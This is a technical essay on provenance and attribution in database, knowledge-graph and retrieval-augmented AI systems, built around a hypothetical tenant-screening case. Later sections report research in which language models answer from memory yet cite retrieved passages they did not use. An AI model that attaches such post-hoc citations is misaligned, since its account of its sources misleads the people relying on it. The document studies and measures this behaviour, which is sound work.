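One safe route is enough for a Pac-Man player, but Ana Ruiz needs to know every way the system could reach the finding against her. With *k* = 1, the system keeps *ab* and drops *c*, which removes the broker from the record, so she would not learn that it had listed her. If an auditor sets *b* to 0 to test the effect of withdrawing the match, the probability calculated from the record is 0, but the correct figure is 0.5.

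The recorded derivation may not even be the most likely one, because Scallop discards derivations at every step. Suppose an intermediate conclusion follows from either fact *f*, with probability 0.5, or fact *g*, with probability 0.6, and the final rule needs both that conclusion and *f*. Fact *f* alone is enough for the answer. But with *k* = 1, the engine keeps only *g* at the intermediate step and ends up with *fg*, which has probability 0.3. An auditor reading this record would wrongly conclude that the answer needs *g*.

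For queries without negation, dropping derivations can only make the calculated probability too low. With negation, it can also make the probability too high. The probability that Ana Ruiz has no unpaid judgment is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. If the engine has kept only *ab*, negating it gives "not *a* or not *b*". The more likely of these is "not *b*", with a probability of 0.4, so the system would overstate the chance that she has no unpaid judgment.

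A larger *k* helps, but no fixed value is always enough. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, point out that *k* limits the number of derivations the engine keeps, not the error, which depends on the probability of the derivations it discards. If an answer has a thousand independent derivations, each with a probability of 0.001, its probability is about 0.63, but an engine with *k* = 3 would compute only about 0.003.

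They propose a search that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer's probability. It repeatedly picks an undecided fact, considers the cases where it is true and false, and stops exploring a case once the answer is settled. For *ab* + *c* the search could go like this:

| Case settled | Answer | Probability of the case | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 0 | 1 |
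| *c* true | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| *c* false, *b* false | no | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| *c* false, *b* true, *a* true | yes | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| *c* false, *b* true, *a* false | no | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The search can stop at any row, and the true probability is guaranteed to lie between the bounds. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, argues that approximations without such a guarantee make people less confident that a model is reliable, and that guarantees matter especially once the model is in use.

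Dropping derivations doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Valentin and colleagues trained systems to identify plants from their leaves, Scallop reached 77.1 per cent accuracy with top-*k* proofs and 76.9 per cent with exact reasoning, but exact reasoning took ten times as long. When the task was to add two handwritten two-digit numbers, exact Scallop didn't finish within the time limit. The top-*k* version averaged 82.6 per cent, with large differences between runs, while the new method's exact version reached 91.0 per cent. These figures are averages over many test questions, so they don't show whether the record behind a particular refusal is complete.

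A guaranteed probability can also come without a complete attribution. If the landlord asks only whether the finding has a probability of at least one half, the search can stop after its first case, which involves only the broker's listing. The answer is correct, but the search never uses *a* or *b*. The method is fast partly because it avoids building the full provenance. An auditor could still set *b* to 0 and run the search again if the company has kept the facts and the program.

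*DeepProofLog* (2025) describes a system that expresses each classification as a proof, and calls its decisions "fully interpretable" for that reason. One proof shows a reader one way to reach the answer, but it can't show that correcting the facts in it would change the answer, since there may be other proofs. A shortened record is therefore enough to explain a finding to Ana Ruiz, but not to tell her what she has to correct. To tell her that, the company needs either the full Boolean provenance or the means to recompute it, and its records should at least state whether the engine dropped any derivations.

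### Where the input probabilities come from

All these calculations take the probabilities of the stored facts as given. A model's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often it is right, for example if about 60 per cent of the matches it scores at 0.6 are correct. Neural networks can be confidently wrong about the facts even when the final answers are right.

Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to read pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. A program then reported whether the two digits differed. The only training signal was whether that report was correct, so a network that read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would still lead to correct reports. In all 20 training runs the system learned to answer correctly, but in 11 the network had swapped the digits. The provenance of answers from those 11 runs would contain false facts with high confidence.

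Since the training data fits both readings equally well, a well-calibrated model shown two different digits would give "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" a probability of 0.5 each. A model that treats the digits as independent can't do this. If it gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, it also gives "0 then 0" and "1 then 1" a probability of 0.25 each, and its final answer is no better than chance. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent models can express this kind of doubt only in extremely rare cases. They trained another model to assign probabilities to whole pairs, and it learned the even split. Scallop and most similar systems assume that facts are independent.

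The most reliable remedy is to label the intermediate facts themselves, but this is expensive. Errors in those facts are common enough to justify some checking. In Scallop's test on family relationships, the language model extracted 84.69 per cent of the relations correctly. If the errors were independent, a chain of three relations would be correct only 61 per cent of the time.

The screening company could have clerks check a sample of matches that the software scored at about 0.6. If only 30 per cent were correct, the company should lower *b* to 0.3. The probability of the derivation through the court's record would then fall from 0.54 to 0.27. The finding as a whole would fall from 0.77 to 0.635 if the broker is an independent source, and to 0.27 if it copied.

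## Systems that return the derivation with the answer, and what they cost

A provenance polynomial is useful to an auditor only if some system recorded it. Free software can record them for ordinary databases, typically doubling or tripling a query's running time. Recording them for a knowledge graph can take far more computation. If a language model builds the graph from text and writes the query, the polynomial is still exact, but any errors the model made in the graph or query carry over into it.

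### How ProvSQL records a derivation

ProvSQL is an extension for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system. The user chooses which tables to track, and ProvSQL adds a column that gives each of their rows a random identifier. When a query reads a tracked table, ProvSQL rewrites the query so that it also computes annotations, and PostgreSQL then runs it in the usual way. For the finding against Ana Ruiz, the rewriting makes these changes:

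1. The join of the court and match tables also produces a new identifier, which stands for *a* times *b*.
2. Each projection keeps the identifier column, which the original query would have dropped.
3. Where the original query removes duplicate rows, the new one groups them and produces an identifier for the sum of their annotations.

The landlord still gets a single row, "Ana Ruiz", with one identifier in an extra column. Two more rules cover subtraction and aggregates. Sen and colleagues prove that the five rules together give exactly the annotations the algebra prescribes. If a query uses a part of SQL the rules don't cover, ProvSQL returns an error. This is inconvenient but safer than returning a wrong derivation, which a user couldn't tell from a right one by looking at it.

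The identifier in the result refers to a gate in a circuit. Here it is an addition gate whose inputs are the broker's row *c* and a multiplication gate that takes *a* and *b*. All queries add their gates to the same circuit. ProvSQL computes a gate's identifier from its operation and inputs, so a second query that combines *a* with *b* reuses the existing gate. A circuit can also be much smaller than the polynomial it represents. For example, multiplying ten sums, each of two facts, takes 19 two-input gates, but the product has 1,024 terms when multiplied out.

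An outsider can also use the identifiers to check for changes. Rerunning the same query on the same tables produces the same identifier, so a different one means the query or the tables have changed. A matching identifier doesn't prove that nothing has changed, because the row identifiers are random and don't depend on what the rows contain. If someone changed Ana Ruiz's debt from £900 to £90, the derivation of the finding would keep its identifier.

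Early versions of ProvSQL kept the circuit in a database table, which caused conflicts between queries running at the same time. ProvSQL now stores it in separate files outside the database, so a company that backed up only its tables would have identifiers that nobody could interpret. The software also has to keep working, since a dispute over a refusal can last for years. Among the older systems that Sen and colleagues review, Perm is an unmaintained offshoot of PostgreSQL 8.3, and Orchestra no longer compiles because some of the software it needs was on servers that no longer exist.

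### What tracking costs in a database

Sen and colleagues tested 29 queries on TPC-H databases of 1 to 10 GB. Overall, queries took two to three times as long with tracking as without, and this ratio hardly changed as the database grew. Two queries had a high overhead, though still below four times the original running time. For another, the overhead vanished at 8 GB because PostgreSQL happened to choose a faster plan for the rewritten query.

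Memory was a bigger problem than time. TPC-H query 1 computes eight aggregates over the largest table, and ProvSQL could not track it on more than 2 GB of data, using a computer with 64 GB of memory. The expression for an aggregate has one term for every row that goes into it, so eight aggregates over millions of rows need a very large record.

Computing probabilities caused more failures. At 1 GB, TPC-H queries 1 and 7 ran out of memory, as did a query that joined eight tables. ProvSQL had already recorded the provenance of all three, so an auditor could still have used that provenance for a deletion test. MayBMS, an older probabilistic database, can use shortcuts in the query itself, but ProvSQL doesn't. Among four queries that allow such shortcuts, MayBMS ran three noticeably faster than ProvSQL and one slower.

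These are mostly queries over whole tables, but a search for one applicant reads only a few rows, so a landlord would probably not notice if it took three times as long. The memory limit would matter more to a regulator who wanted traceable statistics about every applicant.

Two other systems, GProM and DataProv, also rewrite queries, but they run as separate programs between the user and the database. Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025) introduce DataProv in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*. The main differences are these:

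| | ProvSQL | GProM | DataProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | PostgreSQL | PostgreSQL, Oracle, SQLite | those that follow the SQL standard |
| Record for an answer | identifier of a gate in a circuit | contributing rows | polynomial written out as text |
| Record for a total | semimodule expression | contributing rows | semimodule expression |
| Conditions that contain another query | no | no | yes, except "not in" and "not exists" |
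| Subtracting one result from another | yes | no | no |

The form of the record affects how easy it is to read. In an example from Pintor and colleagues, a device has two phone calls of 100 seconds each, for a total of 200 seconds. GProM returns that total twice, once beside each call, so a reader has to know that both rows describe the same total. DataProv returns one row with an expression that adds the two calls.

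DataProv can also show rows that failed a condition on a total. For example, an applicant whose debts totalled £650 would appear with those debts and the comparison "is this more than £700?" That would explain why the assistant had not refused him, which an ordinary list of refusals can't do.

Each team found its own software faster. In tests by Sen and colleagues, their own ProvSQL was generally faster than GProM on the queries that both could run. GProM completed 18 of the 29 queries at 1 GB, ran out of memory on three and didn't support the other eight, but six of those eight were in the test because ProvSQL could run them. Pintor and colleagues report that their own DataProv outperformed earlier systems on many TPC-H queries. A company would do better to choose a system by the queries it needs than by these speed comparisons, since none of the systems supports all of SQL. For example,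 only six of the 22 original TPC-H queries ran on ProvSQL without changes.

### What tracking costs in a knowledge graph

A graph statement has only a subject, a relation and an object, so it has no room for the extra column of identifiers that a table can hold. The usual remedy is reification, which turns each statement into an item that other statements can refer to. Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, uses two statements to record that Olga Tokarczuk won the Nobel Prize. One links her to an identifier for the award, and the other links that identifier to the prize. A query then needs two lookups instead of one.

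These extra lookups can take longer than computing the provenance. *SPARQLcirc* (2026) reports tests in the GraphDB database on a graph of 10.9 million statements. Queries took 8.7 times as long on the reified graph as on the plain one. Also computing provenance polynomials, with a method from *NPCS* (Asma, Hernández and colleagues, 2024), multiplied the time by another 1.9. The total was roughly 16 times the plain query time, but still less than half a second.

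The extra running time depends heavily on how the graph stores its identifiers. Hernández and colleagues compared three schemes on two databases, Virtuoso and Fuseki. With the oldest scheme, reification accounted for 52 per cent of the running time on Virtuoso and 82 per cent on Fuseki. Putting each statement in its own named graph reduced that share to 0.3 per cent on Virtuoso, but only to 44 per cent on Fuseki.

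Wikidata already has identifiers, so its users have this overhead whether or not they want provenance. Hernández and colleagues ran queries on a copy with 942 million statements. On Virtuoso, computing polynomials took 36 per cent of the running time for simple joins and 56 per cent for queries with subtraction. The queries therefore took about 1.6 and 2.3 times as long as they would have without provenance, which is close to ProvSQL's overhead. On Fuseki, the shares were 12 and 30 per cent.

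Circuits were less useful in *SPARQLcirc* than in ProvSQL. *SPARQLcirc* builds one circuit for all the answers to a query, and on GraphDB this took 2.6 times as long as the earlier method. A single circuit saves time only if the answers share sub-expressions, which they rarely did in this benchmark.

Knowledge-graph methods can also trace answers across databases run by different organisations. Asma, Hernández and colleagues (2026) tested their method on federations of up to 200 sources in *Native Provenance Computation for Federated and Non-Federated SPARQL Queries*. Totals are harder to trace. The method of Hernández and colleagues gives only the lineage of an aggregate, so Daniel Moss would see which debts went into his total but couldn't recalculate it from that record.

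### From a passage of text to a polynomial

The systems so far assume that somebody has already filled the store. GraphRAGProv, the system from El Amrani and Galárraga, starts with documents:

1. A language model reads a passage and writes statements for the graph. For each one, it quotes the words that support the subject, the relation and the object.
2. An ordinary program searches the passage for each quotation and records its exact position. If it can't find one, it asks the model for a correction.
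3. Each statement gets its own identifier. If two passages yield the same statement, the graph keeps both copies, each with its own evidence.
4. The model translates the user's question into a SPARQL query.
5. GraphDB runs the query and returns the answer with its polynomial. Every identifier in the polynomial leads back to quoted words in a passage.

In the paper's example, the system answers a question about the film *Kafr Kasem* with "Lebanese" and a polynomial that multiplies two statements. One statement gives the nationality of the director, Borhane Alaouié. The passage calls him "a Lebanese film director" without using the word "nationality", so the model had to interpret the text somewhat even to produce this correct statement.

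El Amrani and Galárraga tried the system on 400 questions from two benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts:

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Query ran | 200 | 198 | 398 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 | 327 |
| Complete trace back to the text | 193 | 118 | 311 |

The model had the benchmark's reasoning and expected answers, so this was not a test on unseen questions. The researchers also gave it only the passages the benchmark marks as relevant, so the system never had to search for them. The table counts every answer the database returned, correct or not. Even with this help, the database returned no answer for a third of the MuSiQue questions.

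### Errors that exact provenance leaves standing

The program checked that each identifier led to a statement and that each quotation was where the record placed it, and all 311 traces passed. El Amrani and Galárraga inspected cases by hand and found errors that these checks can't detect, on the questions about the film director, the game's publisher and the father's birth date.

In the director's case, the model had misread its source, which used "Indian" to describe the film. Searching the source for quotations catches invented ones, but it can't establish what a real one refers to. Suppose a court register names Ana Ruiz as a creditor and the model records her as the debtor. The quotation would be genuine and the polynomial correct, but she could lose the flat because of the error. Someone has to reread the passage to find the mistake.

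In the publisher's case, the query left out the link between the company and the game, so it did not match the user's question. The text supports both statements that the query did use, so an auditor who checked them against their sources would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a query for applicants with a judgment, instead of an unpaid judgment, could list Ana Ruiz for a debt she had paid years ago.

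Both final answers were correct, so a benchmark that scores only answers would count both cases as successes. But the same methods could give wrong answers on other questions. A query that skips the link between game and publisher gives the right answer only if it happens to select the right company.

The third error was that one father had two identifiers. The query returned no answer, so there was no polynomial to inspect, and El Amrani and Galárraga found the cause by looking at the graph and the query directly. A landlord would not be able to tell an empty result like this from a clean record.

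The trace can also show that a benchmark is wrong. MuSiQue marks two passages as necessary for a question about the Caledon River, but the derivation used only one, which contained both facts. El Amrani and Galárraga describe four cases but give no error rates, so their work shows that these errors happen but not how often.

### Certificates and logic programs for retrieved text

A system could instead store a model's reading of a passage as a fact only after an independent check confirms it. Wang and Wu (2026) propose this in *PAGR*, a mathematical design for retrieval systems that distinguishes what a passage states from how a model interprets it. The checker could be a person, or a second model whose disagreements with the first go to further review. The store also keeps a hash of the supporting passage, a short code computed from the text, so an outsider can detect later changes to the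 passage. ProvSQL's random row identifiers don't allow that.

Every derived fact then comes with a certificate, a derivation written out as a tree. One certificate for the finding against Ana Ruiz would have *a* and *b* as its leaves, with the rule that combines them above. A checker confirms that the store has admitted each leaf and that each step applies an allowed rule. Checking takes time proportional to the size of the tree, plus the time to look up the leaves, regardless of how long the original search took.

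PAGR would treat *b* more strictly than the screening assistant does. A match supported only by a model's similarity score remains a hypothesis, however high the score, so the derivation *ab* would get no certificate until someone had confirmed the match. The broker's listing could still get a certificate if the company accepts brokers as sources, even if the broker had merely made the same guess as the software.

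Wang and Wu prove that replacing the search model, the ranking or the language model cannot put an uncertified fact among the certified ones. This follows almost directly from the design, because every certified fact must pass the checker. The proof is still useful to an auditor, who would not have to recheck the guarantee each time the company changed its models. Certified facts are true only if the admitted sources are correct and the rules are valid, which Wang and Wu assume. The guarantee covers only the facts given to the language model, which can still misreport them in its answer.

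Wang and Wu also prove that, with a complete checker, a certified fact can be missing from the results for only three reasons: the search started in the wrong part of the graph, the fact was too many steps away, or the permitted types of path did not lead to it. An engineer can test each explanation by relaxing one setting. The work is theoretical; they have not tested a working system, and they describe the expected benefits as conjectures.

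In *NeSy-RAG*, Gann and Gertz (2026) tested a system in which a language model writes a small program for each retrieved passage in Prolog, a logic programming language. The model then builds a query from the rules in these programs, and a Prolog engine runs it. Because each program comes from a single passage, the engine can report which passage each step relied on.

The programs also show which facts about the user are still missing. When the engine reaches a condition such as "born before 6 April 1935", it prompts the user for an answer. If the user can't answer, the system tries both yes and no. It gives a final answer only if the result is the same either way, and otherwise reports that it needs more information.

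Gann and Gertz used ShARC, a benchmark of questions about rules on the UK government's website. These are the results with the same language model, except for the last row:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 42.8% |
| Prolog programs | 61.1% |
| Language model given the right passage and all the user's details | 64.1% |
| Separate system trained for this benchmark | 77.9% |

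The Prolog system was also faster than RAG, at 7.4 seconds per question against 11.4, partly because it can reuse programs the model has already written. It failed in 2.2 per cent of runs because the model wrote invalid Prolog. It often requested information it didn't need, and it answered "more information needed" to 31 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was yes, though this is better for an applicant than a confident wrong answer.

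These results measure whether the answers were right, but not whether the rules match the passages. In the paper's own sample program, one rule goes beyond its passage. The passage says that people who don't claim marriage allowance "may be able to claim" another allowance if they or their partner were born before a certain date. The model wrote a rule to that effect and, because the prompt told it to add the negative version of every rule, a second rule that everyone else is not eligible. The second rule is a natural inference, but the passage doesn't say who is ineligible. If the system turned someone down under that rule, its trace would still cite the passage as the source.

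### Questions that no query can answer

All these designs can return derivations because they limit what users can ask. A query can use only the facts and relations that somebody has put in the store. If the screening company's graph has relations for debts and addresses, a landlord can ask whether an applicant owes money but not whether a previous landlord's reference sounds reluctant. Someone could add a relation for reluctance, but a model would have to judge each reference, and its judgements would be stored as facts.

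Gann and Gertz's system handles only yes/no questions, and they tested it only on questions that depend on a single passage. PAGR needs a list of permitted relations and a set of valid rules, and Wang and Wu consider the work of writing them the main barrier to its use. GraphRAGProv returns nothing when its query finds nothing, which happened for 71 of the 398 queries that ran.

Other systems, such as KAG, search the text when the graph yields no result. KAG also builds its graph from documents. El Amrani and Galárraga cite figures showing that it answered from the graph in 34 per cent of cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18 per cent on MuSiQue. Searching the text gives users more answers, but the answers found there have no polynomial.

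A fallback is also most likely to run where the evidence is weakest. Suppose the company has no confirmed match between Ana Ruiz and the court's debtor, and the broker doesn't list her. The query correctly returns nothing. If the assistant then searches the text, it may find "A. Ruiz of Leeds" and pass it to a language model, which could link that name to Ana Ruiz without a confirmed match. The company should at least label such answers so that a landlord doesn't mistake them for query results.

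## Answers written by a language model: support, influence and memory

Suppose the screening assistant has fallen back on a text search. It gives a language model three passages: the court's entry (*a*), the match (*b*) and the broker's listing (*c*). The model writes that Ana Ruiz has an unpaid judgment and cites the broker's listing (*c*).

A query engine that reached the same answer could return *ab* + *c*, because each of its operators has a rule for combining annotations. A language model has no such operators. It processes the question and the passages as one text, calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the answer and repeats. Any passage can shift any of these probabilities. No step in the calculation corresponds to using two facts together or to having two alternatives, so there is no point at which to multiply or add annotations.

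The guarantee behind the polynomial is also lost when a language model writes the answer. To find out how the answer would change without a passage, an auditor has to delete the passage and run the model again, rather than set it to 0 and calculate the result. A citation is therefore either more text that the model wrote or the result of a measurement made from outside the model.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

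*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the retrieved document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. It has two documents, one giving Berlin as the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. The model may have answered from parametric memory and then cited any document that mentioned Berlin, which they call post-rationalisation. A reader who opens the nightlife document will see that it doesn't support the answer. But if the model cites the other document, the reader can't tell from the citation whether the model used it.

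Many researchers use two terms from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution means finding sources that influenced it. In the Ruiz case, these sources could be different passages. The broker's listing supports the sentence, so the citation is correct. But the model may have relied on the court's entry because the surname fitted, and that entry doesn't support the sentence without the match.

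Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it into another document without any context, and asked the question again. The model cited this document for the phrase in 12 per cent of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. The model evidently attaches some citations by matching words. The test doesn't measure how often the model answers from memory, because the model could have read a fact in one document and cited another.

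In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that determine whether it cites a source. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other and recorded how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. This tendency depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than they had expected.

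Amplifying the relevant parts of the model by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. An engineer can thus make this model cite more without improving how it uses its sources. The experiments used simple questions and one fairly small model, so other models may cite differently.

### Measuring support and influence

A support check usually works like this:

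1. Software splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It pairs each claim with the passage that the answer cites.
3. An entailment model, which is a smaller model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scores each pair.
4. Claims with a score below some threshold count as unsupported.

This takes one call to the small model per pair and no calls to the model that wrote the answer. It can show that the passage could have produced the claim, but not that it did.

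To measure influence, researchers change what the answering model reads. They usually keep the original answer and calculate how probable the model finds it with different passages. Each calculation takes one pass, meaning one run of the model over a fixed text. Suppose the model gives these probabilities (invented here) to the sentence about Ana Ruiz:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the sentence |
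|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| *a* | 0.40 |
| *b* | 0.05 |
| *c* | 0.85 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.80 |
| *a*, *c* | 0.90 |
| *b*, *c* | 0.85 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.90 |

Leave-one-out removes each passage in turn and measures how much the answer's probability falls. Without *c*, it falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so *c* scores 0.10. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) instead defines the score as log *p*(answer | all passages) − log *p*(answer | all passages except this one). Either way, a passage scores low if the others can replace it, and the counterfactual test for database facts has the same weakness.

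Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many passages at once:

1. Split the text that the model read into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random selections, giving each source an even chance of inclusion.
3. For each selection, calculate the probability of the original statement in one pass.
4. Fit a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the result by adding up one weight for each included source. The fitting method favours formulas in which most weights are zero.
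5. Use the weights as scores.

ContextCite fits the formula to the logit of the probability, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a sum of weights fitted to the probability itself could exceed 1. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 selections were enough to fit weights for 98 sentences. Fewer selections than sentences can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

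Shapley values can also use these probabilities, averaging the change that each passage makes over all orders of arrival. These are the scores for the invented example, calculated from plain probabilities, with a surrogate fitted to all eight rows and free to use any weights:

| Passage | Leave-one-out | Surrogate weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (court) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| *b* (match) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
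| *c* (broker) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The surrogate weights here are the Banzhaf values. All three methods rank the broker first, but leave-one-out makes every passage look unimportant.

The court's entry also scores higher than the match, although the two must tie under the polynomial *ab* + *c*. This is because the model, given only the entry for "A. Ruiz of Leeds", would still write 40 per cent of the time that Ana Ruiz has an unpaid judgment (second row of the probabilities). That number should worry an auditor more than any of the scores, and it can be found only in the separate runs.

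Another method compares the probability the model gives each token when it has all the passages and when it has none. If the probabilities for the words "unpaid judgment" hardly change, the model would probably have written those words without the passages. This takes two runs of the model, but it doesn't show which passage mattered. *Attributing Response to Context* compares the probabilities with and without each sentence, which shows which sentence mattered but takes a separate run for each one.

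### What the measurements cost

For an answer based on ten passages, the methods need roughly this many runs of the answering model:

| Method | Runs | For ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | none | 0 |
| With and without all passages | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | one per passage, plus one | 11 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 |
| Sampled Shapley values | about ten per passage | 100 |
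| Exact Shapley values | one for every selection | 1,024 |

With 20 passages, exact Shapley values would need over a million runs. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) computed exact values for questions with ten documents each and used them to judge approximations made with 32, 64 or 100 runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives ten runs per passage as a rule of thumb.

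Exact Shapley values meet Shapley's four conditions for any quantity that depends on a selection of documents, even when the documents interact. This contradicts the claim by Nematov and colleagues that the conditions generally fail for retrieved documents because of interaction. Interaction is a difficulty because one number per document can't predict what removing several documents would do.

Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out much faster by combining several shortcuts:

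- The software stores intermediate results for the text before the removed passage. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.
- It removes whole paragraphs first and then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. In one test, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
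- A smaller model from the same family does the scoring. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion.

Together, such shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so that scoring the sources takes about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer. Liu and colleagues judge their approximations by how closely these match the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect approximation would share leave-one-out's weakness.

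Some Shapley methods that require less computation are meant for paying publishers whose text an AI system uses. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) needs fewer runs because it groups similar documents. It also tests simpler rules and finds that equal shares differ from the Shapley values by more than 150 per cent on average, and shares based on relevance by more than 30 per cent.

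*MaxShapley* (2025) reports using less than 6 per cent of the tokens that a full calculation needs. A language model scores once how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and simple arithmetic turns those scores into each source's share. Part of the saving comes from measuring support instead of influence, so a publisher whose article agreed with the answer could earn a share even if the answering model had ignored it.

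### Replacing a value and asking again

To test such methods, researchers need cases where they know whether an answer came from the passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, create them by editing the passages:

1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
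3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, the claim came from the passages. If it gives the original value, the claim came from parametric memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

They also discard cases where the value appears in the question. In one example, they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages for it. In another, the model followed an edited passage and wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, which is false but matches the passage.

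Abbas and colleagues ran six open models on 800 questions from ASQA, a benchmark of factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question:

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
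| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, presumably because they store more facts. The model family matters too, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest in size. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation.

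The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, 8.2 per cent at the usual 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 per cent at 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is two centuries off, so Abbas and colleagues describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change, which gives the lowest rate, is the fairest test of where an ordinary answer comes from.

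In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the false value and the true one, with a warning that the source looked wrong. The test was not designed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues count them as claims from the passages. Leaving them out would raise this model's rate from 13.3 to 20 per cent.

An earlier version of the test edited the passages but not their titles, so the true year could still appear in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This mistake inflated the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.2 to 18.7 per cent. Abbas and colleagues found it because human judges kept disagreeing with the automatic labels. In a later check of 120 items, the majority of three judges agreed with the corrected labels 82.8 per cent of the time.

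### Detecting claims from memory

Checking every answer by rewriting passages is slow, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether faster methods could find the claims that came from memory. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score |
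|---|---|
| With and without passages, at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| With and without passages, over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Entailment check | 0.51 |
| ContextCite (on one model) | 0.51 |

Leave-one-out did poorly because several passages often contain the same value, so removing one hardly changes the answer's probability. Removing a passage also has little effect when the model has memorized the value.

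Abbas and colleagues say the entailment check failed because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check approves the citation. This explanation is convincing for ordinary use, where memory and source usually agree and even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong. But it can't explain this test's result, because the edited passages no longer agreed with the claims from memory.

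None of the 35 claims that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value. A careful reader would have noticed that the answer gave 1977 and the passage gave 1952. Yet the entailment model gave higher average support scores to claims from memory (0.33) than to claims from the passages (0.21). Three other entailment models did little better, so the result also reflects these models' weakness with numbers, which a better checker might not have.

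The best method has a different problem, because it detects whether a model has a value stored, even when the model took its answer from the passages. Without any passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the value for 220 of the claims. It relied on memory for only 29 of these and followed the edited passages for the other 191, so a detector that flagged every value the model could produce from memory would be wrong most of the time.

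For this reason, flagging suspicious claims was not worthwhile if a missed claim and a false flag were equally bad. At the best precision in the tests, 45 of every 100 flags would be right and 55 wrong. However, a missed claim could easily be worse, because a false flag only makes a reader check a sound citation. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile once the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3, the threshold is 25 per cent, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32 per cent for the largest Qwen model, but not at all for three of the six models.

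The researchers also specified which value the detector should examine. When it had to examine every number in the answer instead, its score on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

All six models are open and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the rates for the largest commercial models could be quite different. The detector needs token probabilities that closed models don't provide. An auditor could still use the substitution test on a closed model, since it only requires editing the passages and asking again.

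It covers only claims that contain a number, mostly dates. About 70 per cent of the ASQA answers had a suitable value, compared with only 16.5 and 21.8 per cent of the answers on two benchmarks with longer explanations and lists. Those two benchmarks yielded only seven claims from memory in total.

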